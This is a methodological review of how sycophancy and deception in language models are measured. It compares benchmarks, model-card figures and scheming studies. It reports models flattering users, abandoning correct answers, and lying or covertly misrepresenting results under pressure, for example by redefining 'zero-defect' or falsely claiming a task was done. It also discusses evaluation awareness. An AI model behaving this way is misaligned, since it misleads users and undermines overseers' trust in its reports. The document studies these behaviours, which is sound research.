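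SycEval and ELEPHANT scores may also not be comparable across papers, because researchers modify the benchmarks. Yang and colleagues replaced SycEval's algebra problems with school mathematics and left out changes from wrong answers to right ones, which they consider "not clearly an error". They also reported ELEPHANT rates without subtracting the human rate. *SyPS* (2026) uses ELEPHANT's Reddit posts but counts a reply as sycophantic if the model's verdict clears the poster.

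### Seventy papers in eight cells

Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy, published from 2023 to 2026, and sorted the behaviours along two dimensions. The first is whether the model responds to the user's position (a checkable claim or an opinion) or to the user as a person (their traits or emotions). The second is whether it does so explicitly, as in open agreement or praise, or implicitly, through tone, framing or omission. The table shows the number of papers in each cell, and a paper can appear in several cells.

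| The model responds to | Explicitly | Implicitly |
|---|---|---|
| A checkable claim | Contradicts a correct answer to match the user's error: 44 | Carries on without correcting the user's error: 11 |
| An opinion | Adopts or endorses it: 30 | Slants the framing or evidence towards it: 16 |
| The user's traits | Praises the user's ability, character or work: 12 | Shows deference or lowers its standards: 1 |
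| The user's emotions | Endorses them, warranted or not: 11 | Puts comfort first, for example by leaving out unwelcome feedback: 5 |

SycEval belongs only in the first cell. Ye and colleagues place ELEPHANT in four cells, the two for opinions and the two for emotions, so the benchmarks share no cells.

As with the psychotherapy studies, an average over this literature would mostly reflect the measures researchers use most, which here test whether a model gives in to the user on factual questions. Only one paper covers implicit deference to the user's abilities, so its result would hardly affect the average.

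### What 106 experts agree on

Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 researchers who had written about sycophancy or a related topic, to find out whether the scattered literature had a shared idea behind it. Of the 106, 47 had written papers in the review. Among all those surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. They agreed much less when rating 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic).

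The experts gave their highest average rating, 2.13, to changing from a correct to an incorrect answer after the user objects. Ye and colleagues had classed the opposite change, from incorrect to correct, as non-sycophantic. The experts' average for it was 0.14 points from neutral, but individual ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.75. Changes from incorrect to correct make up three quarters of SycEval's 58% sycophancy rate.

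Ye and colleagues report two reliabilities for the ratings, 0.184 for a single expert and 0.960 for the average of all 106. The first means that about 18% of the variation in individual ratings comes from differences between the behaviours that the experts see in common. The rest comes from experts who see a behaviour differently, rate everything more harshly, or answer carelessly. These individual quirks partly cancel when many ratings are averaged. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average over k raters is

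kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.184 and k = 106, this comes to 0.960. Any panel of 106 people who agree this weakly would produce the same figure, so it isn't separate evidence of agreement. A panel of ten would get 0.69. Another 106 similar experts would put the 24 behaviours in nearly the same order, but two experts chosen at random would often disagree about whether a particular behaviour is sycophantic. The 0.184 matters more for a reviewer of the literature, because each benchmark reflects the judgment of one small team.

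But the 0.184 probably overstates the disagreement. Before calculating it, Ye and colleagues reversed the scale for the nine behaviours they regarded as non-sycophantic. This put correcting the user's errors at the same end of the scale as flattery, which removed a distinction that most experts make. Without the reversal, the published means and standard deviations imply a single-expert reliability of about 0.33, which is still low.

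Experts rated bending to the user's position as sycophantic whether the model did it openly (an average of 1.13) or subtly (1.20). When the behaviour was directed at the user as a person, explicit forms such as unwarranted praise averaged 1.15, but implicit forms such as a deferential tone averaged only 0.14. Many experts would therefore not consider some of what ELEPHANT measures, such as softened advice, to be sycophancy.

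### Tests that split sycophancy further

Other researchers have divided sycophancy along different lines. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, found five approaches to measuring it:

- giving the model a description of the user and checking whether its answers shift to suit
- asking "Are you sure?"
- planting misleading keywords in the question
- pairing an image with a false statement about it
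- having a second language model label the replies

The last is a way of scoring replies and could be combined with any of the others, so even this list mixes two kinds of choice. Batzner and colleagues' main criticism is that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the replies, even though sycophancy means seeking human approval. They suggest using narrower terms, such as "agreeableness bias", when a study hasn't asked people how they perceive the replies.

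Rehani and colleagues have since developed the Social Sycophancy Scale, which people or language models use to rate whole conversations. Ye and colleagues report that the ratings separated into three factors, or groups of questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. The factors are uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and users object to some more than others. A chatbot could therefore get a higher overall score by becoming more excitable, even if it agreed no more readily than before.

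A newer scale seems to support a single construct, but its items might agree for other reasons. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had language models rate replies on six items. Cronbach's alpha, an index of how closely item scores vary together, was above 0.99 out of 1. But the researchers had designed those replies to range from non-sycophantic to "hyper-sycophantic". If all kinds of sycophancy increase together in those replies, the items will agree even if they measure different things. Alpha was still above 0.92 for replies that current models had generated. That could mean the behaviours do occur together, or that a judge model forms one overall impression and gives all six items similar scores.

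syco-bench is a useful contrast because its designers did not rely on one scale. It consists of four separate tests of sycophancy, and models' scores on the four correlate only weakly. A single syco-bench average would therefore say little about how a model did on any one of them.

### How the percentages end up in one paragraph

Most readers meet these results in the related-work section of a paper, where a few sentences have to cover a whole field and even careful researchers blur distinctions. Gupta and colleagues, whose own study depends on such distinctions, begin with models that echo users' opinions. They then say that "the behavior" is not confined to opinions, and cite a finding by Laban and colleagues that asking "are you sure?" flips 46% of models' answers on classification tasks. This is reasonable as background, and their next paragraph explains how the benchmarks differ, but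 a reader could easily take the 46% as a measurement of how often models echo users' opinions.

The sycophancy rates of 46% from Laban and colleagues, 58% from SycEval, 48% from ELEPHANT and 9% from Anthropic measure different things, so they do not form a range of 9% to 58% for a single quantity. The 46% is how often models changed their answers. The 58% is how often they changed between right and wrong answers, and most of those changes were corrections. The 48% is the share of conflicts in which a model told both sides that they were not at fault. The 9% comes from about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, whereas the other three figures come from prompts that researchers designed to bring the behaviour out.

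The sentence also wouldn't be good background for every study of sycophancy. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths study an AI that selects evidence to fit the user's current hypothesis. According to Ye and colleagues' summary, this made it harder for people to discover a hidden rule and left them overconfident. None of the four percentages measures how often chatbots select evidence this way.

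### In defence of the broad name

Researchers still have good reasons to use the word "sycophancy". A broad name helps people find related work, and the near-unanimous concern among experts suggests that it describes a real problem. Experts' average ratings are also stable enough to show which behaviours are central and which are marginal. In Cheng and colleagues' theory, the behaviours are related because giving in to a user on a factual question and validating a bad decision both protect the user's self-image.

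However, behaviours that share a description don't necessarily rise and fall together. Cheng and colleagues themselves conclude that different types of sycophancy "are not straightforwardly correlated", and other researchers have found that models represent agreement and praise separately. A reviewer can answer a broad question like "Does this chatbot pander to people in any way?" by listing several results, but the shared name isn't enough to predict one result from another.

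The eight cells shouldn't simply replace the single construct either. Ye and colleagues found that the experts' ratings fitted both one-factor and two-factor models poorly, and the eight-factor model was too unstable to use. The taxonomy is a sensible way to sort papers, but nobody has yet shown that models have eight corresponding tendencies.

Researchers could instead reserve "sycophancy" for giving up a correct answer under pressure, the behaviour that experts rated highest, and find other names for the rest. That would make results easier to combine, but it would exclude much of what the public means by the word. When OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it described the model as "overly flattering or agreeable". A test of whether the model abandoned correct algebra answers could easily have missed the flattery.

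## Model cards that report less sycophancy

OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 and then edited the remaining version's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. System prompts are easy to change but affect behaviour less than further training does, so OpenAI trained its next model, GPT-5, to be less sycophantic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the model that August, contains two measurements of how well this worked.

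### Two measurements of GPT-5

In the offline test, OpenAI gave each model the same set of messages, which resembled real ChatGPT traffic and could draw out a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. The online measurement used real conversations from early A/B tests, in which some users get the new model while others keep the old one. In a random sample of replies, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

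These drops are large, but it is hard to tell what was measured. OpenAI doesn't define sycophancy in the card's section on it, or give the unit of the offline score. If 0.145 means that 14.5% of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic, then GPT-5 was sycophantic about a third as often. If it is an average severity, GPT-5 might have been sycophantic just as often but more mildly. The online figures describe frequency, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. A 69% fall could be from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%.

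OpenAI deserves some credit for its choice of baseline. It compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o rather than the version it had withdrawn, which would have made any successor look good. But it also used GPT-4o as the baseline for the reasoning model, which it compares elsewhere in the card with o3, an earlier reasoning model. Without a score for o3, readers can't tell whether the new training made reasoning models less sycophantic or whether they were already less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

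More seriously, OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used that score as a reward when training GPT-5, and it doesn't say whether the offline test used the same scoring method. If it did, the lower score partly shows that GPT-5 learned to avoid what the scorer penalises, which may be only a narrow kind of sycophancy. The A/B tests don't settle this, because a person or an automated scorer still had to decide which of the sampled replies were sycophantic.

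### Better than GPT-4o, and still sycophantic

Ye and colleagues contrast OpenAI's claim with GPT-5's results on ELEPHANT, a benchmark that tests for face-saving replies to people who want advice. They write that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on that test, and they treat this as another case of inconsistent results under one label.

Both results can be true, because OpenAI reported a change in sycophancy since GPT-4o, whereas Ye and colleagues describe its level. A model can improve a great deal and still validate people far more than another human would. ELEPHANT also counts softened advice, which OpenAI's scorer may well not count.

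GPT-5 may not have improved on personal advice at all. Suppose that 5% of GPT-4o's replies to all users were sycophantic, and that replies to requests for personal advice made up one of those five percentage points. If GPT-5 cut the other four points to 0.55 and left that one unchanged, the total would fall to 1.55%, a drop of 69%. OpenAI's card has no breakdown by topic that would rule this out.

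An outside test supports OpenAI's report of less sycophancy, though it measured something closer to flattery. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) summarises a study by Kirgis and colleagues in which a language model played the user in 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Kirgis and colleagues rated the intensity of sycophancy, which they defined broadly as overt praise or sycophancy towards the user. The average rating fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and from 1.98 to 0.77 through the API, which lets developers' software send prompts to a model directly. This is decent evidence that GPT-5 praises people less than GPT-4o did. The broader claim that GPT-5 is less sycophantic would need a comparison of the two models on ELEPHANT before it could cover the behaviours in ELEPHANT.

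### What an unchanged test can show

Developers can reasonably reply that an unchanged internal test can show a real decline even if it measures sycophancy imperfectly, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy can still show weight loss. Only developers can run A/B tests on their own users, and those tests cover what people really type. Both kinds of test are a good basis for narrow claims, for example that GPT-5 scored 64% lower than GPT-4o on OpenAI's offline test.

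The narrow claim becomes less useful if developers train their models on material like the test. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) reports a pattern consistent with such training. Parikh asked 106 models to confirm choices between two defensible options, such as two names for a cat, using both a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?") and a leading one ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). GPT-3.5-Turbo answered yes to the leading question 4 percentage points more often than to the neutral one, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so 28 points less often. Claude models went from 7 points more often (Claude 3 Haiku) to 39 points less often (Claude Sonnet 5.5).

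On this test, the newer models no longer appear sycophantic, and some agree less often when the user adds "right?". But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", 105 of the 106 models agreed more often than with the neutral question, by 24 points on average. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" and 48 points more often after "I've settled on". Parikh's experiment can't show why newer models aren't swayed by "right?", and training against such phrases is only one possible explanation. If it is correct, anyone who tracked sycophancy with that question alone would have reported a steady improvement in models that still defer to users who phrase things differently.

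The trend also depends on the neutral question. When Parikh used "Should I go with Luna?" instead, models agreed 71% of the time, up from 48%, which left more room for a leading version to lower agreement. The average effect of "right?" went from −7 points to −17. Older models now also agreed less when the question included "right?", and release order within a model family no longer predicted the size of the drop.

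When a developer replaces a stale test, the new scores form a trend only if someone also runs the old models on the new test. OpenAI did this in October 2025, when it made new tests of how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations and ran both the August version of its default model and the October update on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes new scores for earlier models. In its section on responses to harmful requests, OpenAI warns that scores from older cards are generally not comparable because the policies, graders and datasets change. The card's chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations and alignment have no heading for sycophancy, so they give no newer sycophancy score to follow GPT-5's 0.052.

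### When the users change

Sycophancy rates in real conversations can also change because people start using a chatbot differently. In conversations where people asked Claude for guidance, Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of those where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. If the share of conversations with pushback rose from 5% to 40% and these two rates stayed the same, the overall rate would rise from about 9% to about 13%, and Claude would appear to have become more sycophantic.

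The difference between 18% and 9% doesn't prove that pushback makes Claude twice as sycophantic. Conversations with pushback are probably longer, so they contain more replies that could be sycophantic. People may also push back more on subjects where Claude is more sycophantic even without pushback.

A/B tests largely avoid this problem because both groups use the product at the same time. OpenAI's 69% is therefore better evidence about GPT-5 than a comparison between the production rates of two different years would be. In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI itself cautions that estimates based on production traffic are imperfect, partly because the traffic and its own evaluation methods drift over time. (That caution concerns disallowed content, but it applies equally to sycophancy.)

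### Three generations of Gemini

An outside researcher can avoid differences in tests and users by running old and new models on the same prompts at about the same time. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) did this with eight Gemini models from three generations and collected 8,830 replies over about ten weeks. The 350 prompts included false assumptions, claims of authority, requests for help with something unethical, and demands for praise. Each prompt ran once with no added instructions, once with a short instruction to challenge false premises, and once with a longer reasoning procedure. A judge model scored each reply for sycophancy from 1 (neutral or refusing) to 5 (enthusiastic validation).

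Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42. Keough concludes that resistance to sycophancy didn't improve, although scores on scientific reasoning and coding tests rose a lot. The generation in between was worse. Without added instructions, the three generations averaged 1.90, 2.64 and 2.01.

The flat trend between the first and third generations depends on which models and prompts someone compares:

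| Models compared | All prompts and instructions | Demands for praise, no added instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Flash to 3.0 Pro Preview | 1.43 to 1.42 | 2.77 to 3.19 |
| 2.0 Flash to 3.0 Flash | 1.43 to 1.53 | 2.77 to 2.64 |
| 2.5 Pro to 3.0 Pro Preview | 1.94 to 1.42 | 4.15 to 3.19 |

Someone could report a large improvement by starting at 2.5 Pro, or worse performance by comparing 2.0 Flash with 3.0 Pro Preview on demands for praise. Keough's headline pair also compares a small, fast model with a flagship, because the audit had no Pro model from the 2.0 generation. Comparing Flash with Flash is fairer, and the result is slightly worse on the full set and slightly better on demands for praise.

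The averages of 1.43 and 1.42 also include the two sets of replies given under instructions meant to stop the models agreeing too readily. Those instructions pushed most scores towards the minimum, which makes the models look more alike. With no added instructions, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest average of the eight models, at 1.86, so 3.0 Pro Preview must have been at least somewhat more sycophantic than it.

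On a scale that starts at 1, the percentage reduction depends on whether scores are measured from 0 or from 1. Keough reports that the short instruction cut sycophancy on demands for praise by 60.9%, from 3.27 to 1.28. Measured from 1, the lowest possible score, the same scores fall from 2.27 to 0.28, or by 88%.

### A pass for flattery

Keough's judge also scored how far each reply refused the request, and Keough converted that score to a pass or fail. A reply passed if the model refused or offered an alternative, and failed if it carried out the request. This result explained only 29% of the variance in the sycophancy scores, so knowing whether a reply passed helps only a little in predicting its sycophancy score.

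Most of the gap exists because refusing and not flattering are different behaviours, as Keough acknowledges. The paper's title suggests that pass/fail grading is too coarse, but this is a small part of the problem, since even the full refusal score could explain no more than about 35% of the variance. One prompt asked the model to confirm that a new colour called "Blellow" was a breakthrough. The model called the user a visionary and brought up Leonardo da Vinci. The judge gave the reply the maximum sycophancy score, but it still passed because there was nothing harmful to refuse. Altogether, 19% of the replies passed despite a sycophancy score of 3 or more.

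A trend based on the verdict can therefore look different. On prompts with false assumptions, the pass rates for the three generations were 97.5%, 98.4% and 97.4%, which don't show the setback in the middle generation. On demands for praise without added instructions, the rates were 72%, 43% and 63%. The verdict also makes the short and long added instructions look equally good, with pass rates of 99.9% and 99.4%, although their average sycophancy scores were 1.16 and 1.42.

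Keough acknowledges the audit's weaknesses, some of which are serious. The main judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which was also one of the eight models and got the lowest score. A judge from another developer, DeepSeek V3, scored the replies lower on average, but by a similar amount in each generation, which gives the trend some support. The human check is much weaker. Five people, including Keough and three relatives, rated 73 replies, and their sycophancy scores correlated with the judge's at only 0.23. A Claude model wrote most of the prompts. Because the audit reuses the same 350 prompts throughout, Keough estimates that the 8,830 replies carry about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. With data like these, a difference of 0.01 between two models is too small to be meaningful. The setback in the 2.5 generation is much larger, and it also appears when Keough compares the generations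 prompt by prompt.

### The API and the app

Unlike OpenAI's A/B tests, most published tests don't use the product the public uses. Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies tested models mainly through APIs. Consumer apps can add system prompts, safety filters and memory, or route messages to different models, and any of these might change the replies.

To test whether this matters, Klem and Peters ran an adapted version of ELEPHANT on four models through both the API and the consumer website. They used 1,000 of the benchmark's Reddit posts and 1,000 of its two-sided conflicts. The table shows the average rate across the four behaviours ELEPHANT measures.

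| Model | API | Consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

For three of the four models, the API results understate how sycophantic the consumer version is on this test. Random variation is unlikely to explain this, because Klem and Peters submitted every prompt three times on the websites, and 15 of their 16 comparisons led to the same conclusion each time. Their results can't show which feature of the websites causes the difference.

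DeepSeek seems to be the exception, but its lower average on the website comes entirely from one behaviour. It cleared both sides of a conflict 82.3% of the time through the API and 43.0% on the website. The other three behaviours were on average about 3 points more common on the website. DeepSeek's website is therefore less sycophantic than its API only if the average includes the first behaviour.

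Kirgis and colleagues also found a difference in the opposite direction for GPT-4o, which was less sycophantic in ChatGPT than through the API, while GPT-5 scored about the same in both. They measured overt praise, so this doesn't contradict Klem and Peters. The system prompt that OpenAI edited after the rollback could also explain the GPT-4o difference, but nobody has tested that. A developer can edit a system prompt at any time without releasing a new model, and a score from the original model card would then no longer describe the product.

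## Deception rates that count different behaviours

"Deception" is harder to define than "sycophancy", because researchers also disagree about whether a model has to know it is misleading someone for its behaviour to count. Published deception rates for recent models range from 0% to more than 99%, depending on the test.

The broadest quantity that goes by this name is the rate of false statements, whatever their cause. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured something narrower, which is how often a model under pressure contradicts what it says without pressure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the model, reports how often the model's reasoning responses were deceptive in realistic ChatGPT conversations. (The announcement also describes the sycophancy score of 0.145 from the GPT-5 system card as 14.5% of replies, so that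 score was a frequency and not an average severity.)

OpenAI also worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, to measure *covert actions* in staged scenarios. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) defines these as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The researchers used them as a stand-in for scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda.

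| What the rate counts | Out of | Who or what judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a factual error, whatever the cause | Replies to prompts resembling ChatGPT traffic, with web search on | The announcement doesn't say | About 80% fewer with GPT-5's reasoning model than with o3 |
| Statements that contradict the model's own unpressured answer | All 1,500 test examples | A language model extracts the answers and a program compares them | From 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2) |
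| Responses whose reasoning a monitor flags as deceptive | Reasoning responses in conversations resembling ChatGPT traffic | An automated monitor | 4.8% for o3, 2.1% for GPT-5 |
| Covert actions | Staged tasks from 26 evaluations | The announcement doesn't say, but the researchers relied on reading the models' reasoning | 13% for o3, 0.4% after special training |

OpenAI reports factual errors separately from deception, but *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) classifies tests of factual accuracy as deception benchmarks. OpenAI also doesn't explain in its announcements what the monitor treats as deceptive, how often it is wrong, or whether the 13% is a share of all runs or an average over the 26 evaluations.

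### What counts as a lie in MASK

Ren and colleagues start from a standard definition of lying as stating something one believes to be false, intending someone else to believe it. They take a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief. They ask the question three times, add two indirect questions if the answer is a yes or no, and record "no belief" if the answers are inconsistent. Separately, they give the model a prompt with a reason to say something else.

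Suppose a model correctly gives the 2020 US poverty rate as 11.4% when asked neutrally, but writes 4% in a press release for a client who wants good news. The 4% figure is a lie by this definition. If the model had also given 4% when asked neutrally, the press release would be inaccurate but not a lie.

The method measures honesty separately from knowledge. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Developers therefore can't assume that a new model that makes fewer factual errors also lies less.

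Part of the fall in honesty could come from the denominator, though. Ren and colleagues divide the number of lies by the number of all examples, including those where the model had no consistent belief to contradict, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often. If two models each lie in half the cases where they have a consistent belief, but the smaller model has one in 60% of the examples and the larger in 90%, their lying rates will be 30% and 45%.

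The denominator also includes evasive answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the examples, so its honesty score was 73.4%. But no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of them, so Claude must have dodged the question, refused, or had no consistent belief in at least 27%. Small differences between models, such as the one between GPT-4o's lying rate of 44.5% and GPT-4.5 Preview's 43.5%, also mean little, because the automated labels matched manual ones in only 86.4% of 150 validation cases.

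In MASK, Ren and colleagues build the intention to mislead into the scenarios instead of checking whether the model has it, and in some scenarios the intention is the user's. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six types of prompt, which include requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods and requests to generate disinformation. A model that complies with these requests helps its user mislead other people. Other prompts test whether the model will misreport a fact to the user, and both kinds of lie count equally towards the rate.

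As a check, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o about its statements again in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its non-evasive answers agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. This is decent evidence that the model could identify which of its statements were false, but not that it was trying to make anyone believe them.

MASK also doesn't count it as lying when a model states nothing false but leaves out a fact that would change the reader's mind. The same reply could count as a covert action in OpenAI's study with Apollo.

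### From o3 to GPT-5

Several tests of false or deceptive output cover both OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, so we can check whether the rates moved together. In one test, from Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, researchers gave the model a goal in its system prompt, sometimes with a strong nudge to pursue it. They recorded whether the model reported a false value and then stuck to it during an audit.

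| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors in replies to realistic prompts | Baseline | About 80% less likely |
| Confident answers about images that had been removed from the prompt | 86.7% | 9% |
| Deceptive reasoning responses in realistic conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| False value reported in Apollo's test, with the strong nudge | 1% | 21% |

The realistic conversations alone suggest that deception more than halved from o3 to GPT-5, while Apollo Research's test alone suggests a huge increase. Even without the nudge, GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs and o3 in none. This test was unusual, since Apollo found a higher average rate for o3 than for GPT-5 across all its evaluations. But it shows that one kind of deception can become more common while the average falls.

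The rates can diverge because they depend on different situations. According to OpenAI, the most common failures in everyday use are simple ones, such as pretending to have completed a task. Training a model to admit that it couldn't fix someone's code would lower the deception rate in ordinary conversations, but it wouldn't necessarily change what the model does when a system prompt gives it a reason to falsify a number. Few users write prompts like that.

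The anti-scheming training shows a similar gap. OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about written principles before acting. The first principle banned covert actions and strategic deception. Covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Different researchers built the test scenarios independently of the training scenarios, so the models hadn't simply memorised the right behaviour for those tasks.

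OpenAI then tested the training on Chat Deception, an internal test that uses conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. The rate fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, so less than half of the deception remained, compared with about 3% of o3's covert actions. OpenAI cautions that the two results aren't directly comparable because the methods differ, and says it doesn't fully understand why the second reduction was smaller. One possible factor is evaluation awareness, because the training also made models more likely to recognise that they were being tested. It would be wrong to say that the training cut deception thirtyfold in realistic conversations.

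The starting rate of 31.4% on Chat Deception is more than six times the other starting rate of 4.8%, even though OpenAI describes both sets of conversations as representative of production traffic. OpenAI doesn't name the model that scored 31.4%, so part of the gap could be a difference between models. Chat Deception also includes prompts that might cause a model to be deceptive, so its conversations may be harder than average.

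### Fifty benchmarks under one definition

Shi and colleagues take their definition of deception from an earlier survey by Park and colleagues, and it is broad enough to cover all these results. They count a model as deceptive if its outputs systematically create or maintain false beliefs in the people who receive them, whether or not the model has a goal in doing so. They coded 50 benchmarks by what the model misrepresents, how it does so, and whether the benchmark concerns *behavioural* deception (a side effect of training, with no evidence of a goal) or *strategic* deception (which serves a goal).

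They report that all 50 benchmarks test fabrication, meaning the production of false content. Only 18% test omission, and three touch on what they call pragmatic distortion, in which true statements mislead through framing or emphasis. Behavioural deception accounts for 58% of the benchmarks. (The first figure should probably be 49, since their own table lists AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions, under omission alone.)

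The broad definition makes it easier to see that research on lying and research on hallucination share a serious gap, since both mostly test for false statements. A reviewer who looked at only one of these fields might not notice this. A chatbot that described a drug's benefits accurately but buried its side effects could do well on nearly all of these benchmarks. The survey also found that 76% of the benchmarks concern deception of users, while only 16% concern deception of the people or systems that evaluate a model.

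The drawback is that results about hallucination, sycophancy and scheming all count as results about deception. The list includes TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and ELEPHANT, the benchmark of face-saving replies on which Gemini did well. Suppose a model has a deception rate of 40% on each of the 50 benchmarks, and better access to reference works halves its rate on the 29 behavioural ones. Its average rate would fall to 28.4%, and someone could report that deception had fallen by 29% even though the model schemed as much as before.

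The strategic label is also less informative than it sounds. Shi and colleagues say that strategic deception requires evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as a way to advance that objective, and chooses its output for that reason. Yet they code MASK as strategic, even though Ren and colleagues assume the intention instead of testing for it. The codes therefore seem to describe what each benchmark is about, which may differ from what its scores can show.

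The definition also refers to false beliefs in recipients, but researchers typically measure behavioural deception by comparing outputs with known facts, human judgments or calibration criteria. A fabricated citation therefore counts as deception even if every reader would spot it.

A reviewer can't rely on names to tell these benchmarks apart, because at least two are called DeceptionBench. The one in Shi and colleagues' list, by Huang and colleagues, covers real-world scenarios such as healthcare and education. The other, by Ji and colleagues, compares a model's answers to neutral prompts with its answers to prompts that encourage deception.

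### Misleading the user, or helping the user mislead

MASK mixes lies told to the user with lies told on the user's behalf. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in a test of seven models on software engineering tasks.

In Liu and colleagues' *active deception* tasks, the user asks for something impossible but doesn't ask the model to be dishonest. For example, one user wants proof that a system has no defects, based on a few days of limited testing. They count a response as deceptive if the model recognises the problem but presents the goal as achievable. If the model doesn't recognise the problem, they record a hallucination or capability failure. Without added incentives or pressure, only 2% of cases were failures of this second kind.

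In their *passive deception* tasks, the user openly asks for help with misleading someone else, for example by writing a report that a failed deployment succeeded. Any substantive help counts as deceptive, even if the model adds a warning. ("Passive" is an odd word for this, since the model may write the entire false report.)

GPT-5.5 was deceptive in 2.5% of the active tasks and 44.2% of the passive ones. Claude Opus 4.8's rates were 3.3% and 0%. Each model gave 120 responses for each type, so the two differed by one deceptive response on the active tasks and by 53 on the passive ones. Someone who had only the active results would consider GPT-5.5 as honest as Claude. Averaging GPT-5.5's two rates gives 23%, a poor estimate of either one.

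The two behaviours also respond differently to pressure. When the user threatened negative consequences or insisted on completion, the average rate of active deception rose from 49.9% to 68.5%, while passive deception barely changed (64.3% and 65.2%). GPT-5.5's active deception rate rose from 2.5% to 55%. In one case, without pressure, it wrote that testing couldn't prove the absence of all defects. Under pressure, it said the system qualified for a "zero-defect launch" by redefining the term as a launch with no open blocking defects in the current tests, without clearly telling the user that it had changed the standard.

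Liu and colleagues reran four of the models with an added instruction to be honest and explicit permission to refuse unreasonable requests. Active deception fell from 63.1% to 17.7% and passive deception from 78.8% to 39.8%. The results varied a lot by model, and Kimi-K2.6 still helped with 83.3% of the passive requests. Summarising these results as "the instruction reduces deception" gets the direction right but leaves out how much deception remains and whom it would mislead.

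The active rates depend on weaker evidence than the passive ones. To find out whether a model had recognised the problem, Liu and colleagues asked it to write its thoughts before its answer, but these may not reflect how it reached the answer. Kimi-K2.6 judged both types and was also one of the models tested. Its judgements matched human labels on 94 of 100 responses and didn't obviously favour its own answers, since it gave itself the highest passive rate, at 99.2%.

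### Rankings that change with the incentives

Pressure can also change which model looks most honest. In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as agents that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. They define deception as goal-directed behaviour that misrepresents the situation, such as claiming to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that the file doesn't exist.

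Each of the 1,532 tasks has two versions. The neutral version makes a routine request. The induced version is the same except that it adds one of four things: pressure, such as a threat of replacement; an incentive, such as a better ranking; an opportunity, such as a system that doesn't check the agent's claims; or a conflict between goals. Another model, Claude Fable 5, judged the results and agreed with human annotators in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

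The inducements raised the deception rate for every model in all three families of tasks. The rankings changed most in the long tasks, where an agent has to revise its earlier records as new facts arrive.

| Model | Neutral | Induced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3.1% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.5% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 33.1% | 94.0% |
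| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 50.5% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.1% | 78.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.7% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.3% | 83.3% |

Grok 4.5 has the second-lowest rate in the neutral versions and the highest in the induced ones. Claude Opus 5 goes from the highest rate to the third-lowest. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.1, so the neutral results are almost useless for predicting the order under inducement. Five of the induced rates are between 94% and 100%, so the order among those models means little, but Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 clearly reverse their order.

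The reversal is weaker in other types of task. The same calculation gives a rank correlation of about 0.5 for tasks that involve reporting tool results and 0.6 for coding. Which model deceives more also depends on the type of task. With inducements, DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived more often than Claude Sonnet 5 in the tool tasks (80.6% against 36.2%) but less often in coding (21.9% against 68.1%).

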